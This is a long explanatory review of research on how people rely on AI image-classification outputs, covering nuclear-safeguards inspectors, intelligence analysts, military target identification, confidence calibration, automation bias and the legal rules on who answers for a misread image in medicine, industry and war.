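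The drawback of additional boxes is that someone has to check each one. Matzen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored a system while doing another task, and frequent false alarms harmed their work more than frequent misses did. The best balance between false alarms and misses depends on the consequences of each. In *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues emphasise that information must not be missed in safeguards work. This favours extra boxes as long as analysts have time to check them.

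### Cooling towers, experts and novices

Identifying an industrial building takes more knowledge than telling a T from an L, so the Sandia team repeated the task with images of hyperboloid cooling towers, the tall, narrow-waisted towers found at many power stations. Both safeguards experts and novices took part. The simulated output was right 80% of the time.

Wrong outputs hurt novices more than experts. Matzen reports that novices were more likely to go along with them, and according to the team's final report, novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the hardest images. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) report that false alarms also lowered performance here, although they had done little harm in the letter task except at the highest accuracy. They suggest that this is because cooling towers are harder to identify than letters.

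The presentations show these results in bar charts without printed rates, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Matzen's slides also state that wrong outputs did not hurt the experts, "just like" in the letter task. That is hard to reconcile with the journal paper, in which people with boxes found fewer of the Ts that the boxes missed than people without boxes did. The comparison between experts and novices is better supported than the claim that wrong outputs do not hurt experts.

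### A voice assistant that gives a location or its confidence

Sandia later tested whether more information would help inspectors working on site. Inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material and return to check them for tampering. Coram, Divis and colleagues (2024) simulated this task online in *Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors*. Participants looked at 75 images of seals and decided whether to keep or replace each one, while a simulated voice assistant called VAL reported tampering or normal wear. VAL was right about tampering 80% of the time.

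In one study of 237 people, some participants also heard where the suspected damage was, such as "on the front lower left". In another, with 158 people, some heard how confident VAL was, such as "with 70% confidence". VAL gave these details only when it reported tampering.

Participants followed about a third of VAL's wrong reports. Those who heard its confidence followed fewer wrong reports and dismissed false alarms faster, but did not trust VAL more. Those who heard a location rated VAL slightly more trustworthy and reliable. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface* that such explanations can build trust without affecting performance.

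VAL sometimes read out the wrong identification number for a seal, and participants were supposed to notice. Those who received locations or confidence levels missed more of these errors, even though all the wrong numbers occurred on seals that VAL had reported as normal, for which it gave neither detail. Coram and colleagues suggest that emphasis on the main task can draw attention away from a secondary one. Explaining some verdicts can apparently make people less careful with verdicts that come without an explanation.

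VAL also reported normal wear on five seals that someone had tampered with. As with images that had no box, participants had no location or confidence level to help them recognise the error. But they could inspect the seals themselves, and Gastelum and colleagues note that most of the task was possible without listening to VAL. The participants were members of the public, working without the noise, time pressure and jet lag that inspectors face.

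### Analysts who want a choice

Most of the Sandia participants had no professional stake in the answer. Stephen Hood of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, studied the attitudes of people who do. Hood's *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023) describes conversations with intelligence analysts and managers that revealed a "troubled relationship" with AI. Some analysts enjoyed working with it, while others avoided it whenever they could.

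Hood then ran two sets of experiments on how people use AI recommendations. Participants who considered themselves non-experts accepted significantly more recommendations when the format changed each time. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the recommendations came with more explanation, but they engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. They also said they relied more on the better-explained advice, but their decisions did not show this increase.

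Professionals who could choose how much explanation they received were more accurate whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. Hood suggests that the choice may matter more than the amount of explanation. That would suit an intelligence agency, because analysts who need only a location could keep the display simple while others asked for reasons. But the experiments were surveys, so they do not show how an analyst would use the choice during a day of searching satellite images.

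Hood recommends that managers assess how well the analyst and AI perform together, as well as how accurate the AI is alone. For image searches, this assessment has to include images without boxes. An agency could mix in images of known facilities that its software had failed to mark, then count how many its analysts found.

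## Military target identification: trust based on testing and stated confidence

Some of Hood's intelligence analysts could choose how much explanation they received, but a military operator may have to act within seconds on an automated identification that comes with no reasons. Wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it can kill people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification failed, contributing to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to favour the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the opposite failure. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

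Both teams ran the same experiment, first with the public and then with army cadets. Participants received advice on identifying aircraft but no reasons for it, so the results show what people rely on when they have no explanation.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Their guide listed three features to compare: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

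After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten test rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. The easier pictures partly obscured the features, and the harder ones hid one feature completely. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

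The only other thing participants learned about the adviser was whether it "has undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or was still undergoing both. Horowitz and Kahn call these the high-confidence and low-confidence conditions, but the adviser never said how sure it was about a particular aircraft. The researchers also randomized whether the advice was right, so the extensively tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one, about half the time.

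The main measure was how often participants switched, meaning that their final answer differed from their first. They switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, it contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds. The average participant therefore switched to the advised answer in a little under half of the disagreements.

Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points for the algorithm and 1.6 for the human analyst, while harder pictures raised it by about four. People whose general trust in AI was below average hardly responded to the description of the algorithm's testing. Those with more trust switched noticeably more often when they were told the algorithm had finished its testing.

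People also took their own practice results into account. Those who got every practice round wrong switched answers in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. This was reasonable, but most participants had little skill to rely on. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who know a little to follow it too readily, and people who know a lot to use it sensibly. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. To test their expectation, they built an index of AI background from 0 to 1 that combined a short quiz, questions about exposure to AI, and questions about programming and everyday applications.

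Switching after AI advice followed the predicted curve. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the switching rate rose from 20% among people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most.

The fall at the upper end is less certain than it appears from these figures. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions completely correctly. The published coefficients give 16% only at an index score of about 1, but the highest score anyone reached was 0.86. At that score they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

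Switching also measures how much participants relied on the AI, not whether that reliance was appropriate, so the rates alone don't show that 20% is too little, 25% too much and 16% about right. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. When switching changed whether their answer was right, it changed it from wrong to right about half the time for those with little AI background, as one would expect from random advice, and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose when to follow it, though this result covers only part of the sample.

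### The same task at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Average AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Switched after advice from a fully tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
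| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (easier pictures) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Its confidence intervals, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, do not overlap. The switching rates are less certain, because overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary tables as in its text. In both, cadets switched less than the public.

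Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having finished testing, while the comparison group responded to both descriptions in almost the same way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-founded trust. Relying more on tested equipment would be sensible in practice, but it could not help the cadets here because both advisers were equally unreliable.

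Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. But the cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, so it apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

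The result for correct advice probably includes cadets who already had the right answer. Otherwise, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in nearly every round where the AI was right, which is implausible given that they got 77% of the practice rounds right. The study therefore doesn't establish how readily cadets accept a correction. The result for wrong advice is more reliable because it counts cadets who switched to a wrong answer.

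### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They did not assign cadets to training at random or test them before and after it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presents the effect of training as a finding.

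The groups also differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar, and came from nine countries. Cadets were much better at the task, and someone who recognises an aircraft has good reason to ignore advice that misidentifies it. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for the other differences. This is evidence against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets, although training in making decisions under pressure might have. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A trial that trained some soldiers before the test and others afterwards would show much more reliably whether the training works.

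The experiment provides a baseline for judging explanations. Participants saw the AI's advice without reasons, and on the easier pictures, young members of the public followed wrong advice about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. An explanation that pointed to a wing tip would let people compare the wing tip with the guide. Its value would depend on how far it lowered those rates without making people reject correct advice. On the harder pictures, one feature was completely hidden, so no highlight could have let people check the AI's verdict.

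### When a confidence score is worth following

A statement that a system has passed extensive tests applies equally to all its verdicts, whereas a confidence score can vary from image to image, so the supervisor can use it to find the verdicts most likely to be wrong. This requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence should be right.

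Suppose three systems each sort 100 aerial images and get 80 right. The operator has time to check only 50 and starts with the lowest-scoring ones.

| | Scores shown | Verdicts that are right | Calibrated? | Errors among the 50 images checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | No | 10 on average |
| System B | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | Yes | 10 on average |
| System C | 98% on 50, 62% on the other 50 | 49 of 50, and 31 of 50 | Yes | 19 |

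System A is overconfident. System B is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which verdicts are more likely to be wrong, so checking half the images finds half the errors. System C is no more accurate than the others, but its scores help the operator find 19 of the 20 errors. A useful score therefore has to be calibrated and also separate likely errors from verdicts that are probably correct.

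Calibration also depends on the images. A system calibrated on photographs of familiar aircraft may be badly overconfident when a new type appears.

### Classifiers that flag unfamiliar objects

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied classifiers designed to lower their confidence when an image falls outside their categories. Developers include such images in training and change the training objective so that the network learns to give them low scores. The laboratory calls these calibrated classification models.

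In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues showed 130 people screens of 15 cat and dog images, each labeled by a classifier. On average, three labels per screen were wrong, and participants had 15 seconds to correct them. Each image's border showed the classifier's confidence, green for at least 80% and yellow for less. One group worked with a calibrated classifier and the other with a conventional one that showed high confidence whether it was right or wrong.

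People with the calibrated classifier wrote more often that they trusted it and used the colours to decide what to check. One participant kept losing bonus money until they focused on the yellow borders. People with the conventional classifier more often described checking every image themselves. Meyers and colleagues counted written comments, which show what people remembered or chose to mention. They also summarise earlier experiments in which people with calibrated classifiers made better and faster corrections.

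A low score can mean that an image is ambiguous or that the object is unfamiliar. Harris, Capiola and colleagues compared the two with another 130 people in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. They told participants that the system had been trained to recognise only cats and dogs. One group saw it misidentify cats and dogs, while the other saw it label animals it had not been trained on, such as squirrels, as cats or dogs. Each screen showed 15 animals, and the five it had mislabelled all had yellow borders.

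| | Mistakes on cats and dogs | Mistakes on unfamiliar animals |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Seconds per correction | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| How clear the system's workings seemed, from 1 to 5 | 2.85 | 3.18 |

The unfamiliar animals made the system easier to understand. Participants could see that its confidence was low for a squirrel because it could identify only cats and dogs, whereas the other group had to guess whether low confidence was due to the lighting, the angle or the breed. But those who understood the system better corrected slightly fewer of its mistakes. Harris and colleagues suggest that they may have become complacent, or that the small difference was due to chance. Ratings of the system's performance and people's willingness to rely on it did not differ significantly between the groups.

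The border partly served as an explanation because it showed people what the system could not handle, as NIST's principle of knowledge limits requires. It was also close to an ideal warning, because it flagged every mistake. A real system will sometimes make mistakes while reporting high confidence, and an operator who has learned to check only images with yellow borders would miss them. Some participants avoided this risk by also checking images with green borders, but the confidence display then saved them little work.

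### How one error changes trust

Operators also learn about a system from its mistakes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw a classifier judge 14 images, either all correctly or with one false alarm, which came first, last or somewhere in between. An earlier group of 117 people had rated how serious each possible false alarm would be.

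Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end. Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. One participant commented that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error did.

Operators have good reason to trust a system less after a serious false alarm, since mistaking a harmless object for a threat could get people killed. The timing of the error is a weaker reason to lose trust, because a classifier that errs on the first image is just as accurate as one that errs on the last. After an early mistake, some participants regained confidence as they saw the system get the remaining images right. A military unit that surveyed its operators immediately after a bad error could therefore find a very different level of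 trust from one that waited a week.

Freel and colleagues found significant differences between particular combinations of severity and timing only in the military setting, and conclude that people are less forgiving there. However, neither the setting nor its interaction with severity and timing had a significant effect in the overall analysis, so the evidence that the two settings differ is weak. The study measured only trust, and only after false alarms, so it doesn't show whether people would have overruled the classifier more often or how they would have reacted to a missed threat.

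### Explanations while the system is failing

*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used simulated airport baggage screening rather than a military task, but it did include explanations and measure behaviour. The 280 participants checked X-ray images of bags with an AI system that was right on the first 12 bags, wrong on the next three and right on the final 24. The three errors were all false alarms for some participants and all missed weapons or tools for others. The researchers chose easy images for these errors so that an attentive person could spot them.

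Some participants saw a heatmap, some saw two similar objects from the training images, and a smaller group saw no explanation. Explanations appeared for every bag, only for difficult bags, or only when participants asked for them. Participants could also open a bag to learn for certain what was inside, but this caused a ten-second delay.

Wang and colleagues found that the kind of explanation significantly affected how often people followed the system when it was wrong. The type of error affected how often they asked for an explanation or opened the bag during the error, and how far they followed the system afterwards. Trust ratings, however, depended on when explanations appeared, so a developer who adjusted the display to raise trust might not change how people handled errors.

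As with the nuclear inspection images, participants had no highlight to check when the AI missed an object. At most, they got a one-sentence message that the system had found nothing suspicious. They could still open the bag, but an operator who must identify an approaching aircraft within seconds usually has no comparable way to check the AI's answer.

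## Who answers for a misread image: medical, industrial and military rules

When an AI system misreads an image and its supervisor accepts the result, the rules for determining how the error happened and who is responsible differ between a hospital, a factory and an army. Three hypothetical errors illustrate the differences.

A hospital's AI system finds nothing on a chest X-ray, and the radiologist agrees. A year later the patient learns that a tumour was visible on that X-ray. In a factory, an inspection system passes a circuit board with a cracked solder joint, and the worker approves it. The board is used in an electric heater, where it overheats and burns the heater's owner. In a war, software identifies a farmer's lorry in drone footage as a missile launcher. The operator accepts the label, and a strike kills the driver.

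### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state its accuracy and foreseeable risks. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require a reason for each verdict. A system that shows only a score might comply if the instructions tell the hospital how to interpret it.

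Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that human supervisors can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. The article calls for effective oversight but doesn't specify how many errors supervisors should catch. Awareness alone may achieve little, since people warned about missed targets in the Sandia letter experiments still overlooked most of them. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

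Under Article 86, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a system's output has the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That person might learn that a score counted heavily against them, but not how the network calculated it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

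The postponement covers three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 86. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent summary of the amending law, lists eleven changes and does not mention Article 86. The article's right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027.

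The table applies these rules, and the law on compensation, to the three errors.

| | Missed tumour | Missed board defect | Misidentified lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Usually don't apply | Don't apply |
| Article 86 | Usually doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Who must explain, and to whom | The provider to the hospital, and the doctor to the patient under medical law | The manufacturer to a court, if the owner sues | The operator and commander to military investigators |
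| Who answers for the harm | The doctor or hospital for carelessness, the software company for a defective product | The manufacturer | The commander and operator under military law, and their state |

### The missed tumour

The EU AI Act classes a tumour detector as high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 86 gives people a right to learn what part an AI system played in a decision, but it covers only systems listed in Annex III, so the patient has no such right under the Act. Software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first may be an exception, because Annex III includes emergency triage. EU data protection law gives people a separate right to information about fully automated decisions, but that hardly helps a patient whose X-ray a radiologist also read.

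Even the duties towards the hospital may turn out weaker than the table suggests. The amending law allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, where product laws such as those on medical devices already give equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, a year before the articles start to apply to medical devices. The new duties also do not apply to a detector already on sale before August 2028 as long as its design stays the same, and hospitals can keep buying new units of it.

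In the United States, a software company might hope to avoid device regulation by showing doctors its reasons. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 does exempt some software that supports doctors' decisions. But according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January by the Food and Drug Administration, the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
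2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

A tumour detector fails the first condition however good its explanations are. The FDA gives the example of a program that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program unless it also analyses the image to produce the findings.

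The guidance justifies the exclusion mainly on the grounds that image software has counted as a device for many years. The experiments with clinicians suggest a better reason, which is that a doctor can check a recommendation based on a treatment guideline against the guideline itself but cannot retrace how a network turned an X-ray into a score. In the Michigan team's experiment, biased models made clinicians less accurate, and most of that loss remained when the clinicians were also shown heatmaps.

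The FDA's advice on the fourth condition also asks for a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, which is very different from a heatmap. The account should let doctors judge whether the method, data and results fit their own patients. The output should point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because doctors are unlikely to have time for the review and, in the agency's view, automation bias increases under time pressure.

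The FDA regulates the safety and effectiveness of a detector classed as a medical device, but that status doesn't entitle the doctor or patient to a reason for each result. If the patient sues, a US court will ask whether the radiologist met the standard of care. European courts ask broadly similar questions under national law.

The patient may also sue the software company. For products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, a new product liability directive expressly treats software as a product. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the software was defective if the company refuses. This gives the company a reason to keep records of how its system behaved.

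### The missed defect

Under the amended AI Act, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, so it is not high-risk on that ground. The exemption does not apply if a failure of the system would endanger health and safety. A program that checks a heater's casing for scratches is exempt, but one that checks its solder joints for cracks may not be, because a missed crack can cause burns.

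Even where there is danger, the inspection system is high-risk only if it is a component of a product covered by one of the Annex I laws, or is itself such a product, and that product requires outside assessment. An ordinary electric heater falls under none of those laws. A hospital ventilator is a medical device, so a system that inspects ventilator boards comes closer to qualifying, but the inspection camera stays in the factory and it is doubtful that it counts as a component of the ventilator. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on high-risk classification, which may settle such cases.

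An inspection system built into a machine, for example to stop a robot when a hand comes too close, may well have a safety function. But the European Union has moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 4 applies to factories whatever the level of risk. It requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since July 2026, it has no longer required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, and under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

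The burned owner can get compensation without an explanation of the verdict. Under EU product liability law, the manufacturer is liable for a defective product even without carelessness, whether the AI system or the worker missed the crack. The manufacturer has more use for the explanation, because it has to decide which other boards to recall. If the system failed on one type of joint, thousands of boards may have the same fault, but if one tired worker overruled a correct warning, the recall might cover a single shift.

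The worker could have a stronger claim to an explanation than the customer. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance. If the factory fed its inspection records into software that rated workers, and then dismissed someone because of the rating, Article 86 could entitle that worker to an explanation once the high-risk rules apply.

### The misidentified lorry

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, so none of the three articles covers the lorry case. The exclusion depends on the use, so the same software would fall under the Act if border police also used it to search for vehicles.

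The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand.

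The directive's "relevant personnel" need not be the operator. An engineer who can explain the training data to a review board may satisfy the directive even if the operator sees only the label "missile launcher". DARPA instead aims to help the person who acts on the classification, but the directive's approach may suit an operator who has no time to read explanations.

Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. An investigator would therefore ask what the operator and commander knew about the lorry and what they did to check it. The driver's family is unlikely to win compensation in US courts, because the law allowing people to sue the government for negligence excludes claims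 arising from combat in wartime.

It is also unclear whether the directive covers the software at all. A target-recognition program built into a missile is part of a weapon system, but a separate program that sifts drone footage and passes suggestions to analysts may not be, even if its errors lead to the same strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which it says would require a new definition.

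According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, so anyone applying the 2023 wording should first check whether a newer text has replaced it.

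### Records that allow others to reconstruct a decision

Liability determines who pays. Accountability is broader: a decision is accountable if someone can reconstruct it afterwards and justify it to a person entitled to ask. The explanation shown with the verdict is only one of the records this needs. For any of the three errors, an investigator would also want:

- the image and other information that the supervisor had at the time
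- the version of the model, and the cut-off at which it reported a finding
- the verdict, the confidence score and the explanation as they appeared on the screen
- the supervisor's own judgement before seeing the verdict, if there was one
- the time available, the time taken, the final decision and the reason for it
- the results of tests of the system at that site, and its errors since then

The cut-off shows why an explanation isn't enough. The Chapagai study found that a cut-off chosen on one hospital's images can make a network miss almost every case of a disease at another hospital. A heatmap of one missed case would not reveal that the cut-off was the cause. An investigator with the score, the cut-off and the local test results could find it quickly.

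Keeping the model itself also matters, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The stored heatmap shows what the supervisor saw, so it is evidence about the supervisor's conduct. To find out what drove the decision, an engineer has to rerun the same version of the model, for example with parts of the image covered, which is impossible if the company deleted that version after an update.

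The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep those logs for at least six months, or longer if other laws require it. The patient with the tumour learns of the error after a year, when the logs may be gone, so the case would depend on the rules for medical records. The Act also doesn't require the logs to include the supervisor's first judgement. Without it, an investigator can see that the radiologist and the system agreed, but not whether the radiologist first reached a different conclusion.

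### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. A supervisor can accept a wrong verdict through either, and the final decision on file is the same. In the weak kind, the supervisor follows the system without consulting readily available evidence that contradicted it. In the strong kind, the supervisor has seen that evidence and defers to the system anyway.

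The radiologist shows weak automation bias by signing the report after a glance when the system reports "no lesion". The bias is strong if the radiologist notices a suspicious shadow but dismisses it because the system found nothing. Similarly, the drone operator's bias was weak if they never opened a second camera view, and strong if they opened it, saw hay bales on the lorry and still trusted the label.

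Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak kind as negligence where the stakes are high, because the supervisor ought to have checked. In the strong kind, they argue, the supervisor did check but gave the system's judgement more authority than the evidence warranted, and so failed in the duty to exercise human judgement. The two failures may need different remedies. Time to check and a rule to look first may help with negligence, while a supervisor who defers needs to know when the system is unreliable and needs superiors' support for overruling it.

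In their example of the weak kind, 120 medical students prescribed drugs with simulated software. When the software gave wrong advice in simple cases, students made 65.8% more of the errors it recommended than when they worked without it, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

As an example of the strong kind, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of their 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all estimates. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

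These figures don't prove that all 38 reversals were biased. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and knows that the system is usually accurate may reasonably prefer the system's answer, even if it turns out to be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever the system's actual abilities don't warrant it, however unsure the person feels. That may be a good definition of misplaced trust, but it is a harsh standard for blame, because supervisors can act only on what they could have known about those abilities.

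Their example of a loan officer is a fairer test. The officer thinks an applicant is creditworthy but follows an AI warning, although he knows that the system's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes. He can be blamed for ignoring a known limitation. By the same reasoning, a drone operator who knew that the software had not been trained on images of farm vehicles would deserve more blame than one whose superiors had not passed this on.

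A radiologist who searches the X-ray carefully and still doesn't recognise the tumour fits neither description. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if a person with the right expertise could have recognised it, and they exclude evidence that an unreasonable workload puts out of reach. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts spent only a few seconds approving each target proposed by a system called Lavender. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths cannot be explained by automation bias and resulted from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

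An investigator can distinguish these cases only with the right records. Researchers in the pathology experiment could count reversals because they had each expert's independent assessment on file. A hospital could do the same by having radiologists record a first impression before they see the AI's verdict, although this takes time and would make every later change of mind visible in court.

### What mock jurors hold against a radiologist

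Overruling a system also carries a legal risk. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. About 1,300 US adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the approximate share who sided with the patient by answering that the radiologist had not met it.

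| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

Support for the radiologist was 17 points lower in one case and 14 in the other when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI finding. Agreeing with an AI system that made the same mistake gave no significant protection. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore report whatever the system flagged, even when it looked harmless, and patients would have unnecessary scans as a result.

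Some participants in the condition where the AI had found the abnormality were also told that half of the abnormalities the system flagged were false alarms. Fewer of them sided with the patient than among those who weren't told, though the difference was clearer for the brain bleed than for the cancer. A hospital that measures and documents its system's false alarms may therefore protect its radiologists as well as inform them.

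An earlier experiment found a similar incentive to agree with the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Doctors who gave the standard dose faced less blame if the AI system had recommended it. Doctors who rejected the system's advice to give an unusual dose got no similar protection.

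Both experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case, any of which could weaken the effect. Every case also ended in harm, so participants never judged a radiologist who had rightly dismissed a false alarm, though such a radiologist would rarely end up in court. A stored heatmap with a bright patch over the missed tumour might look even worse to a jury than the AI's finding alone, but neither experiment included one.

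Institutions can create the same pressure without a jury. Jovchevski and colleagues describe US doctors who fear being marked as "overprescribers" and putting their licences at risk if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk from addictive drugs. They also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk. These people defer to protect themselves rather than because they trust the tools too much, so explaining a tool's output would not change their behaviour.

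### Blame without the power to detect errors

Critics object that explanations mainly shift blame onto supervisors. Once the screen displays a reason, the company can say that the supervisor had the chance to reject the AI's decision, even if the reason could not have exposed the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

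The AI Act doesn't formally shift responsibility in this way. Articles 13 and 14 bind the provider, and Article 26 binds the deployer, so the radiologist owes no separate duty under them. But in a lawsuit, a company that had supplied instructions, a heatmap and a warning about automation bias to comply with the Act could present them as proof that the radiologist was properly equipped. The mock jurors' reactions suggest that this argument might succeed.

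Whether the argument would be fair depends on what the supervisor could have checked. The factory worker had a picture of a faultless board and could quickly compare it with the board being inspected. If the system had marked the cracked joint and the worker had approved the board without looking, it would be reasonable to hold the worker responsible within the company. In the invented case, the system had not detected the crack, so the display did not help the worker catch it. The same is true of the missed tumour, although a radiologist also has a professional duty to read the whole image.

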